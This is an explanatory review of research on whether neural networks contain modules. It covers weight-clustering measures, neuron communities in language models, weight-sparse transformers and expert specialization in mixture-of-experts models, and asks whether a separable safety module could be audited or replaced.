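Engineers can find the 6502's modules on its wiring diagram, even though disabling its transistors one by one did not reveal them. A neural network's weights, which make up most of its parameters, serve as its wiring diagram, because each weight sets how strongly one neuron's activity affects another's. If a network contained modules, one might expect strong weights within each module and weak ones between modules.

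Looking for such groups checks only half of the definition of a module, that its connections are limited. It doesn't show whether a group does a distinguishable job. Of the five tests, this search is most relevant to encapsulation, because a group with few incoming connections has less information to draw on. Other experiments switch off groups of neurons, which tests localization, specificity and causal role.

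### How to measure clustering

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned trained networks into graphs. Each neuron became a point, and each weight became a line joining two points, with a strength equal to the size of the weight regardless of its sign. They then divided the neurons into clusters and computed the normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = sum over all clusters of (weight leaving the cluster ÷ total connection weight of the cluster's neurons)

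The total counts each internal connection twice, once for the neuron at each end. A lower n-cut means that the clusters are more separate.

Suppose six neurons form two triangles, with edges of weight 1 inside each triangle and one edge of weight 0.5 between them. Each triangle has a total connection weight of 6 + 0.5 = 6.5, of which 0.5 leaves. The n-cut is 2 × 0.5/6.5 = 0.15. If the edges between the triangles added up to 3 instead, the n-cut would be 2 × 3/9 = 0.67. (This is a toy graph. The networks in the study contain no triangles, because their neurons connect only to neurons in adjacent layers.)

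The n-cut divided by the number of clusters is the average share of a cluster's connection weight that goes to other clusters. That share is about 8% for the first pair of triangles and 33% for the second.

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut would take far too long in a real network, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering. It gives each neuron coordinates that place strongly connected neurons close together, then groups nearby neurons. The team used 12 clusters in most experiments.

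The n-cut needs a baseline because any network with a few large weights and many small ones will look somewhat clustered. The researchers therefore randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, usually 50 times, and clustered each shuffled copy. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies, training has arranged the weights into groups as well as changing their sizes.

### Clusters in image networks

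The researchers first trained small, fully connected networks, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, to classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. After the main training, they pruned these networks by deleting weak connections until only 10% of the weights remained. They also tried dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Finally, they clustered several well-known networks that others had trained to recognise objects in photographs.

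| Network | N-cut | Share of weight leaving a cluster | Same share after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no pruning | 10.02 | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| Digits, pruned | 8.88 | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Digits, dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| VGG-16, photographs | 7.80 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 4.13 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3, photographs | 2.91 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Before training, about 85% to 87% of each cluster's connection weight in the digit networks went to neurons outside the cluster. Training lowered this share slightly, and pruning lowered it further. In each digit condition, all five pruned networks had a lower share than all 50 of their shuffled copies, and each photograph network had a lower share than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies.

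These results are statistically convincing, but most of the differences are small. ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 have fairly separate clusters, but so do their shuffled copies, so the separation comes mainly from the networks' design and the sizes of their weights. Filan and colleagues think the likely cause in Inception-V3 is its branching design. Even in the most clustered digit networks, more than two thirds of a typical cluster's connection weight goes to other clusters. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the 2021 paper replaced, described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

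Some networks were less modular than chance. A VGG network trained on small colour photographs, without pruning or dropout, had an n-cut of 8.19, while its shuffled copies averaged 3.82. Small convolutional networks trained with pruning on the same digits were never more modular than all their shuffled copies.

The clustering that did occur seems to come from learning. When the researchers trained networks on random images with more random labels than the networks could memorise, the n-cut stayed at its initial value. Clusters appeared when they cut the number of images to 3,000, few enough for the networks to memorise the labels.

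The researchers also tested two explanations of why learning produces clusters. One was that a network separates computations that can run in parallel. To test this, they trained networks to look at pictures of two digits side by side and give the last digit of their sum. These networks were more clustered, relative to their shuffled copies, than networks that saw the same digit twice. This supports the explanation, because the network can process each half of the picture separately before adding.

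The other explanation was that different regions handle different kinds of input. This is closer to what a safety module would need, since harmful and harmless requests are different kinds of input. The researchers mixed pictures of digits with pictures of vertical lines and expected a lower n-cut than for either set alone, but the n-cut fell between the values for the two sets. This result doesn't support the idea that a network develops a separate region for each kind of input, though it may not generalise because the lines were an artificial task.

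### Why a cluster may not do a distinct job

A network can have structural modularity, meaning clusters in its wiring, without functional modularity, meaning parts that do different jobs. Similarly, two call centres with no phone line between them may answer the same kinds of calls. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, cite evidence that even extremely sparse connections between two parts do not guarantee that the parts do different things.

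The reverse can also happen, because different tasks often need shared information. Lange and colleagues give the example of recognising an object and locating it. Each task helps with the other in a cluttered scene, so cutting the connections between them could worsen performance on both.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that superposition also makes weights hard to read directly, because a neuron's contribution depends on the context. A strong weight between two neurons might matter for one feature and be interference for another, but the graph shows it the same way in both cases.

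Lange and colleagues tried grouping neurons by function instead of wiring. They trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits, kept the 249 that performed adequately, and compared eight ways of measuring whether two neurons do similar things. Four "upstream" measures compare how neurons respond to inputs, and four "downstream" measures compare how they affect the output.

The upstream measures mostly grouped the neurons in similar ways, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families produced very different clusters. For example, two neurons might both respond to the word "poison", but one might push a model towards refusing and the other towards naming the antidote. An upstream measure would group them together, while a downstream measure would separate them. An auditor looking for a safety module would have to decide which kind of group to look for, and the two kinds could be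 in different parts of the network.

The same experiments exposed a flaw in using cluster scores as evidence of modularity. Lange and colleagues expected dropout to lower the scores by spreading functions across many neurons, but it raised them greatly. Dropout had made groups of neurons behave almost identically, apparently so that one could replace another when it was switched off. The researchers suggest that this may also explain why Filan and colleagues found that dropout made the weights more clustered. If so, part of the improvement in the table reflects redundancy rather than a division of labour.

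A more direct approach is to switch a cluster off. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* did this in a network trained on pictures of clothing, switching off one layer of a cluster at a time. It compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from switching off each of 100 random sets of the same number of neurons. Some clusters clearly mattered more than the random sets. Others had statistically significant effects but reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

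Hod and colleagues (2021) continued this work in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They measured a cluster's importance (how much the network depends on it) and its coherence (how consistently its neurons respond to the same features). Clusters based on weights alone tended to be more important and more coherent than random groups, so the weights give some information about function. But a cluster could exceed a random group on both measures and still contribute to many other tasks, in which case it would fail the specificity test.

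In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) started from a function and looked for the weights that perform it. They froze a trained network and then trained a mask, a set of on–off switches for the weights, to keep as few weights as possible while preserving one chosen task. In one experiment, a network learned to add either of two pairs of numbers. It mostly used different weights for each pair, even though a single adder could have handled both. A network could divide a safety behaviour in the same way, for example by using different weights to decline similar requests in different contexts.

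### Groups of neurons in language models

The graph method does not apply straightforwardly to transformers. In the simplest of the image networks, each layer passes information only to the next. A transformer's residual stream links each layer to all the later ones, so there are far more routes between parts than a graph of adjacent neurons would show.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, avoided this by examining one weight matrix at a time. Their measure, C, is the sum of the squared weights inside clusters divided by the sum of all the squared weights, so C = 1 means the clusters are completely separate. Dividing a network into k random clusters gives a C of about 1/k. Splitting an ordinary image network into two clusters gave C = 0.6, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, and they report similar results for Pythia-70m,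 a small language model.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, got further by tracking what neurons do when a model runs. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, ten million passages of text and found the feed-forward neurons that most influenced its prediction of the next token in each passage. They linked neurons that were influential on the same passages unusually often, then looked for groups of linked neurons, which they call communities. They tested each community on passages they had not used to find it. A community passed if removing it disrupted the prediction, and removing the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers instead left the prediction mostly intact.

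One community contains six neurons in six different layers and makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". The researchers used KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes, to measure how much the model's predictions changed. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. The divergence was only 0.053 when the researchers kept those six, plus four that rank among the most influential neurons on more than 20% of all passages, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. Of the passages on which the full community passed both tests, 99.7% ended in "an".

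This is excellent evidence of localization and causal role, and good evidence of specificity. Testing neurons one at a time could have missed the group's role, because the six neurons are largely redundant and removing any one of them had almost no effect. Other communities are more fragile, and one that copies names from earlier in the text depends heavily on a single neuron.

The method found thousands of communities, but together they account for a small part of what the model does. With up to 128 neurons allowed per community, 10.3% of passages had a community that explained the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Only 3.3% had one that explained the contributions of twelve or more layers. The researchers then used another language model to label a large set of communities. About 86% of the passages covered by this set fell under common phrases,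 suppressed words, formatting and grammar, while retrieval and computation made up 2.9% and topics 3%.

Shilov and colleagues speculate that a small dedicated group of neurons is worthwhile when a computation is frequent and needs a precise answer. Choosing a word after "an" fits that description. Deciding whether a request is dangerous is rarer and depends on much more of the text, so it seems less likely to have such a group. Nobody has tested this explanation.

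Other researchers report broader groups. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, into 10, 15 or 20 modules, and finds modules for programming, mathematics and writing at every setting. The labels come from a language model's summaries of the texts that most activate each group, so they are upstream labels in Lange and colleagues' terms. They show what the neurons respond to, which is weaker evidence of what the neurons do than the effect of switching them off. The researchers also choose the number of modules in advance, so finding 15 groups does not show that the network has 15 natural parts.

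### Modules that no neuron belongs to

All of these methods assign whole neurons to groups. Neurons may be the wrong unit, because two tasks can be separable even when they use the same neurons. Suppose one task uses the sum of two neurons' activities and another uses the difference. If the activities are 5 and 3, the sum is 8 and the difference is 2. Switching off either neuron damages both tasks. But changing the activities to 1 and −1 makes the sum 0 and leaves the difference at 2, so only the first task fails.

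In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked first for separate sets of neurons, then for separate subspaces (sets of directions) after rotating the axes, and finally for subspaces that need not be at right angles. They counted a pair as modular only if it showed a double dissociation, meaning that removing either part harmed only that part's task.

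In one study, researchers trained small recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step, on tasks borrowed from brain research, such as responding in the direction opposite to a signal or reporting which of two signals was stronger. Earlier researchers had concluded that one type of these networks had no modular structure. In that type, the best-known way of assigning neurons to tasks scored 0.00 on the study's index of double dissociation. Rotating the axes raised the score to 0.37, and allowing directions that were not at right angles raised it to 0.47.

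Saha and colleagues report that grammar and meaning occupy separable subspaces in language models, despite sharing neurons. They evaluate this result largely by checking which sentences are closest together in each subspace. Paraphrases should be close together in the meaning subspace, and sentences with the same structure but different words should be close together in the grammar subspace. This shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but it is less direct evidence of a causal role than the task failures in the recurrent networks.

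The result weakens any argument that a network has no modules because its weights are tangled. A safety behaviour could occupy its own subspace even if the network's neurons and weights show no division into modules. Such a subspace might pass the tests of localization, specificity and causal role, but it would be harder to replace, because its neurons also serve other functions that retraining may disturb. Saha and colleagues also had to choose the two functions and supply examples of each before they could find the subspaces, so an auditor could not use the method to discover a function that nobody had thought of.

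### Training for separation

If ordinary training doesn't produce clear modules, developers could change the training. Filan and colleagues found a simple way to do this in fully connected networks. Before training, they gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, multiplied the weights between different tags by 0.6, and strengthened those within a tag to compensate. After training and pruning on digits, the share of weight leaving a cluster was 48%, down from 74%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

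*Seeing is Believing* (2023) uses an idea from the brain, where longer connections use more resources. It gives each neuron a position in an imaginary space and penalises each connection in proportion to its length and strength. This favours networks in which neurons that work together are close to each other.

Golechha and colleagues instead divided the neurons into four arbitrary groups and rewarded separation directly, letting training remove the connections between groups. They trained networks to minimise prediction error minus λC, where C measures how separate the groups are and λ sets how much that separation matters. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock) with complete separation between its groups.

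The clusters were no more specialised than before. In image networks, some clusters handled particular classes, such as trucks, but so did arbitrary groups in networks trained without the reward. In Gemma, a language model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialised by question type with or without the reward, and the more modular version performed worse. GPT-2 got 80% of predictions wrong when only one cluster in the tested layer was active.

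Separation had one clear benefit, which was smaller circuits. The researchers extracted the smallest circuit (set of connections) needed to recognise each class in an image network, and these circuits had 61% more parameters on average in the ordinary network than in the separated one. Separation can therefore make a network easier to study without giving its parts recognisable jobs. To get a safety module, developers would also have to control which part does which job, as gradient routing aims to do.

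### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed connections much more aggressively. The OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread a concept across many channels.

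They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and searched for the smallest circuit that still performed each task well. When sparse and dense models had the same pretraining loss, a measure of prediction error, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. Deleting a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, and freezing the rest of the model at its average activity left performance intact. These results meet the localization test and most of the causal-role test for simple behaviours.

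The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe completely. One neuron detects an opening quote, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the quote and copies the second, so the model can close the string with the same type of quote. But even this circuit is not isolated, because its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network and the circuit uses only nine of them.

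A second circuit shows how much an auditor could gain from this kind of access. The model determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. They had not scaled past tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in sparse models have an understandable role, unlike those in the dense models it examines. It also studies only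 small models.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained the two together with "bridges" that translate between their internal activities. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then made the dense model much more likely to use the other type. They suggest building a sparse counterpart for only a narrow set of important behaviours, such as refusal and deception. This might help researchers inspect a safety behaviour, but the dense model would remain as entangled as before, so the behaviour would not become a separate part of it.

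### How far the small experiments carry over

The effects of training methods carry over poorly from one kind of network to another. Pruning made fully connected networks more clustered than their shuffled copies, but it did not do this for small convolutional networks trained on the same images. There is therefore little reason to expect a large language model to follow either pattern. Filan and colleagues say their findings concern image classification.

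The broader finding has held up better. Both image networks and the small language model that Golechha and colleagues examined have weights that overlap heavily between clusters, and the communities in Llama-3.1-8B are real but explain only a minority of its predictions. None of these experiments tested for safety behaviour. Shilov and colleagues used mostly web pages, Wikipedia articles and mathematical text, which contain few requests that a chatbot would refuse. They warn that their method can miss a group of neurons when the text has too few relevant examples, so the absence of refusal from their main examples is weak evidence that no compact group of neurons controls it.

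## What do the experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialize in?

A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into parts, whereas researchers have to search a dense network for groups of neurons. Each expert has its own parameters, and anyone with access to the model can record which experts the router selects for each token. If one expert handled medicine and another poetry, there might also be one for safety, which developers could inspect or replace.

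Researchers have disagreed since at least 2024 about how the experts divide the work. They mainly dispute specificity, meaning whether an expert does little besides one job. Most of the studies did not switch experts off, so they are weaker evidence about the experts' causal role.

### Three answers from 2024

Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them for each token. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, ran texts on many subjects through it and counted the tokens each expert received in the first, middle and last layers. They were surprised to find no obvious pattern by topic. Tokens from biology abstracts and philosophy papers were distributed among the experts in very similar proportions, and only a set of computer-generated maths problems had a slightly different distribution.

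Syntax seemed to matter more. The spaces that indent Python code always went to the same experts, and the pieces of the Python word "self" often did too. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. In the middle layer, 24% to 28% of tokens had the same first-choice expert as the token before, compared with 12.5% expected under random routing. The evidence for syntax is only suggestive, because it comes mostly from a few text samples in which the team coloured each token by its expert.

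Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, reached a different answer with their own models, which have 32 experts in each layer. They also found little specialization by subject, and little by programming language. Human languages showed a clearer pattern, with Japanese and Korean tokens often going to the same expert. The strongest pattern was for individual tokens. The token "ed" went to the same few experts in both "preferred" and "led", as did "an" in "an apple" and "another". One expert received "has", "have" and "had", and another received "can", "will" and "would".

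This pattern could also explain why some experts appeared to specialize in a subject. One expert received many tokens from code and maths, but the tokens routed to it most often included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both. An expert that responded only to token identity would be of little use for safety, because the token "kill" is the same whether the user wants to kill a computer program or a person.

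OLMoE, another open model from 2024, has 64 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, so if tokens were spread evenly, each expert would process 12.5% of them. On specialized text, some experts processed far more than that and others far less. One expert in the first layer processed nearly every token from a collection of scientific papers. Tokens from general web text were spread much more evenly across the experts.

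OLMoE's experts also specialized in vocabulary. In one middle layer, an expert received most occurrences of words such as "God", "Jesus" and "Quran", while another received "daughter", "father" and "husband". Specialization by subject is hard to separate from specialization by vocabulary, because subjects differ in the words they use. An expert may process a lot of text from novels only because novels mention families more often than computer code does. In later layers, the choice of expert depended more on the token the model was about to produce than on the one it had just processed.

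Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the models. Mistral AI is thought to have built Mixtral by copying the feed-forward blocks of a finished dense model into every expert and then training further. Experts that start as identical copies may never become very different. In support of this, Xue and colleagues found the token pattern in DeepSeek-MoE, which its developers trained from scratch, but not in Mixtral. OpenMoE was a weak model, scoring 26.2% on a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%, so it may not have learned enough about context for its router to use.

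### Similar states go to similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the router itself. As described earlier, the router scores the experts by multiplying a token's vector x by a matrix W. For two tokens with vectors x and y, the difference in scores is

Wx − Wy = W(x − y), which is no longer than ‖W‖ × ‖x − y‖

where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch any vector. If two vectors are close together, their scores must be close too, and the router will usually pick the same experts. (It may still pick different ones if two experts are nearly tied.) The paper proves a tighter version of this limit, which counts mainly the directions along which real tokens differ, and checks it in five models.

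Tokens that use similar experts don't always have similar internal states, because a router can ignore some differences between tokens. Suppose two experts' scores are the first number in a token's vector and its negative. The vectors (3, 5) and (3, −5) are far apart, but both give the scores 3 and −3. The paper's abstract calls similarity of internal states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but the paper's measurements support only "sufficient", since they show that tokens with very different states can use similar experts.

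On this account, the router uses the distinctions that earlier layers have already computed and has no separate scheme for sorting text into subjects. This helps reconcile the older findings. In the first layers, a token's vector mostly reflects which token it is. By the later layers, attention has added information about the context, so token identity should affect routing most in the early layers.

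Wang and colleagues tested this in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, by placing the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a text about coding. In the first layer the two occurrences used mostly the same experts, and in later layers they shared fewer. A similar pattern appeared when they placed a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a similar test on a model with 8,192 experts in total, using the token "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". Of all the experts that either occurrence used, only 14% were common to both at the first two steps examined, and 33% at the third. The shared experts mostly handled function words. These few examples are enough to show that token identity does not determine the choice of experts in every model.

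Context can mean something other than subject, however. Wang and colleagues took 30 problems from a mathematics competition, with solutions written by 60 language models, and examined which experts three MoE models used on those solutions. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the expert use. They measured the overlap between two solutions as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either set.

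Solutions to the same problem by different writers had an overlap of about 60% in the experts they used. That was no higher than the overlap between one writer's solutions to different problems, and well below the overlap between one writer's two attempts at the same problem. The writer's style therefore affected the choice of experts about as much as the mathematical content did. Every text compared was a maths solution, so the result doesn't show that texts about maths and, say, law would use the same experts.

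The choice of experts can also change when a model stops reading and starts writing. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model read them. As the model wrote its answer to the exam question, its choice of experts moved away from that pattern. Deleting all but 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised the model's prediction error by less than 10% on prompts, but substantially on answers. Someone looking for a safety expert would therefore have to record the experts that run during the model's reply as well as those that run on the harmful request.

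### How load balancing affects specialization

Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. When OLMoE's developers trained a version of the model with no correction, the first layer initially sent every token to a single expert. It later began to use a second one, and the rest stayed almost idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a load-balancing penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

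penalty = N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to it. With four experts and one expert per token, an even split gives a penalty of 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the penalty is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. OLMoE's developers multiplied the penalty by 0.01 before adding it to the prediction error.

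Experts can specialize by subject despite the penalty. If a quarter of the training text were about medicine, one expert out of four could take all of it and the load would still be even. This is harder when training measures the balance over a small amount of text. If one batch is entirely medical, the penalty pushes the router to spread medical tokens across all four experts. If the next batch is entirely legal, the same happens with legal tokens, and each expert ends up with some of both.

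Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give this as one reason to expect each expert to handle unrelated subjects. The argument depends on batch size. OLMoE's batches contained four million tokens, enough to cover many subjects, so the effect should be weaker there than in a model trained with load balancing over smaller groups of tokens.

Wang and colleagues make a related argument mathematically. They write each token's vector as x = μ + ξ, where μ is what the tokens have in common and ξ is what distinguishes this one. The router's scores are then Wμ + Wξ. If Wμ were higher for some experts, it would raise their scores for every token and make the load uneven. To keep the penalty low, training must make Wμ nearly equal for all the experts. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the ranking nor the weights, so μ has almost no effect on routing. In a batch of medical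 text, μ includes the topic of medicine, so the topic has almost no effect on which experts are chosen.

The proof uses a simplified penalty and assumes small scores, so real training should show the effect only in part. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect could explain why Zihan Qiu and colleagues found earlier that models balanced over small batches use the same experts whatever the topic. Wang and colleagues also find that the router in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing penalty, suppresses the shared direction in deeper layers, while the routers in two models balanced by another method do not. The penalty may explain this difference, but the models' training also differed in other ways, including the algorithm that updates their parameters.

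### Narrow tasks or unrelated features?

Herbst et al. and Lasy et al. both used language models to describe experts, but they disagree about whether one short description can cover what an expert does.

Herbst and colleagues first trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of LaTeX, each from a limited number of neurons. In MoE models a single neuron was often nearly enough, while dense models usually needed several. The gap was largest for models that use a small fraction of their experts on each token. Some of the gap may arise because the researchers kept the best result from any expert in any layer. OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, while a dense model has one feed-forward block per layer.

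They then labelled whole experts. For each one, they found the 20 passages in which its output, multiplied by its routing weight, most changed the residual stream. A language model read these passages and the tokens that the expert promoted, then wrote a one-sentence description. A second language model used the description to predict whether the expert was active in each of 20 further passages, half of which were active. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the model's "active" answers that were right with the share of active passages that it found.

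Many of the labels are very narrow. One expert in OLMoE completes the endings of chemical names, such as "-amine" and "-ase". Another promotes vocabulary from the rules of Dungeons & Dragons. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform specific tasks, and that labels such as "biology" or "the token 'an'" are the wrong sort.

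To check whether the experts affect the output, the researchers wrote test sentences based on the labels. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, an expert for idioms should be active at the second "the" and promote "room". In most cases the labelled expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word. This is weak evidence, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so nearly any expert that the router selects will be among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router skipped the labelled expert 80% of the time, compared with the 87.5% expected for an average expert. The test shows that the labels predict when the router selects an expert, but the researchers did not remove any experts, so it doesn't show what the model would lose without them.

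Lasy and colleagues examined why the router selects each expert. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to break a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally with a single meaning. For each expert, they chose the 20 features that did most to get it selected. A language model described each feature, and the researchers grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 groups.

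If an expert had one coherent subject, all 20 features should fall into one group. If the features were random, they would occupy 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) = 16.6 groups on average. The averages were 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, roughly two thirds of the way from one group to the random average. So the features have something in common, but much less than if they shared a single subject. For example, one expert was active on both C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

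The researchers call this superposed specialization, by analogy with superposition in neurons. Programming directives and spices rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference. Predicting exactly one group is a strict version of the rival view, though, because a broad subject such as medicine could reasonably cover several of the 50 groups.

They also compared ways of describing experts, including an adaptation of Herbst and colleagues' method. For the first two methods in the table, a language model used each description to predict whether the expert was active in a passage. The token-list method didn't need a language model. It predicted "active" if any of the tokens marked in the passage was on the list. The table gives the average F1 scores.

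| Basis of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Passages grouped by feature (Lasy and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Passages where the expert's output is largest (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Herbst and colleagues' method does much worse here than in their own paper, mainly because this test is harder. Only 15% of the passages here activated the expert, compared with half in the original test. With half the passages active, always answering "active" would have scored 0.67. The original test also drew its examples from the passages where experts had their strongest effects. Even the best method in the table leaves a lot of each expert's activity undescribed.

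The two papers can be partly reconciled if Herbst and colleagues' labels describe what an expert does when it is most active, and Lasy and colleagues' features describe everything it does. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of its 128 experts for each token, so the average expert processes 6.25% of all tokens. Text about Iranian districts is a tiny fraction of that, so the expert with that label must either process far fewer tokens than average or do many other things.

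Another of Herbst and colleagues' results fits both views. They sorted the model's vocabulary into broad and fine categories and measured how far each expert's output differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the experts looked much more specialized by fine category than by broad. This could happen if each expert had one narrow task or a collection of unrelated specialities. For example, an expert that promoted only words for cats and roses would look unremarkable if the categories were "animals" and "plants", but highly specialized if they were individual species.

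The two groups still disagree about whether an expert is a sensible unit to interpret. Herbst and colleagues accept that experts are not perfectly specialized, but they consider a short label good enough to treat an expert as an interpretable module. Lasy and colleagues think a faithful description has to list several unrelated cases. Their method could exaggerate the variety, because it groups features by subject and not by the operation the expert performs. For example, it might count closing a bracket in LaTeX and closing one in C++ as two subjects, even though the task is the same. They leave open whether experts group tokens that need similar processing, but it is hard to think of a single task that would cover both preprocessor directives and spices.

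A better comparison would sample from all the tokens an expert processes and weight each by how much the model's prediction changes when the expert is removed. Neither paper did this. For safety, Lasy and colleagues' evidence matters more, because a developer who wants to replace an expert needs to know everything it does, including functions that don't appear in its 20 strongest passages.

### Specialized neurons inside mixed experts

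Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialization among the neurons inside the experts. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the residual stream, accounting for the weight the router gave its expert. They tested six models on nine kinds of text, including chat, code, maths, medicine and Chinese, and marked the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer as important for each kind.

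To test whether these sets were stable, the researchers split the documents of each kind into two halves and repeated the selection on each half. The two sets from the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, depending on the model. Sets from different kinds shared 15% to 24%, and random sets would share about 6%. Some of the overlap could arise because each kind of text uses the same few experts every time. But the measured overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than they calculated this alone would produce, so the same neurons within those experts mattered in both halves.

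Which neurons matter depends on a task's format as well as its subject, so "domain" here covers both. Within one subject or language, the sets of neurons that mattered for multiple-choice questions and for ordinary written text shared only 35% of their neurons on average, compared with 67% for two samples of multiple-choice questions and 61% for two samples of ordinary text.

These neurons are concentrated in a minority of the experts. For a typical kind of text, 13% to 23% of the experts contained 66% to 83% of the neurons that were important only for that kind. The router also sent those experts more of that kind of text than of others. But the same experts also contained neurons for other kinds of text and processed those kinds too.

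This explains how earlier researchers could find subject preferences but no clear subject experts. A count of tokens per expert combines the work of all the neurons inside it, so a highly specialized group of medical neurons may show up only as a modest preference for medicine. The explanation is also compatible with Herbst and colleagues' finding that neurons in MoE models are unusually specialized and Lasy and colleagues' finding that whole experts are not.

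Zhou and colleagues also have some causal evidence, because they used their scores to decide which neurons to delete. When they kept only the half of Qwen3's expert neurons that mattered most across eleven kinds of text, the model solved only 4% of basic programming problems in a test set. When they chose the half using five kinds of text that involve writing out an answer, it solved 66.8%. The neurons kept by the second choice evidently matter for programming. The test is too coarse to show that they do nothing else, since each version of the model had lost half its expert neurons.

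### Would a safety expert form by itself?

Wang, Herbst, Lasy, Zhou and their colleagues were not looking for a safety expert, but their results and the earlier ones give several reasons not to expect ordinary training to produce one.

The first reason is that much of a model's safety training comes after pretraining, when the experts have already divided up the work. After 1% of OLMoE's pretraining, the router already sent tokens to up to 60% of the experts it would use for them at the end. Xue and colleagues likewise found that routing in OpenMoE settled very early.

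Zhou and colleagues ranked models' neurons by importance at successive stages of training and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the order had not changed. The typical correlation was above 0.99 during fine-tuning and later stages, although the first fine-tuning step caused larger changes. This suggests that later training mostly adjusts existing parts. The result can't rule out a small new group of safety neurons, which would barely affect a ranking of tens of thousands of neurons and might not show up on text about maths or medicine.

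A dedicated safety expert would also be underused. In OLMoE, the average expert processes 12.5% of tokens. If harmful requests made up 0.1% of the text (an invented figure), an expert reserved for them would process less than a hundredth as many tokens as the average expert. The balancing penalty discourages this only slightly. With 64 experts, leaving one idle and dividing the tokens equally among the others raises the penalty from 1 to 64/63, or about 1.016. The prediction error probably discourages it more, because the model could predict other text better by using that expert's parameters for it.

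A router could still learn to send harmful requests to particular experts, because models represent harmfulness as a direction in their internal activations, and a router can learn to use such a direction. But the earlier, shared layers would then be recognizing the harm, so the expert would fail the test of separate auditability.

A preference for harmful requests also would not show that an expert did nothing else. Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert that is often active on Spanish text will usually have many other roles, and that Spanish may be a small part of what it does. They apply the same reasoning to reports that switching off a few experts can turn refusals on or off. Those results show that the experts contribute to refusal, but they don't test whether the experts do other things too.

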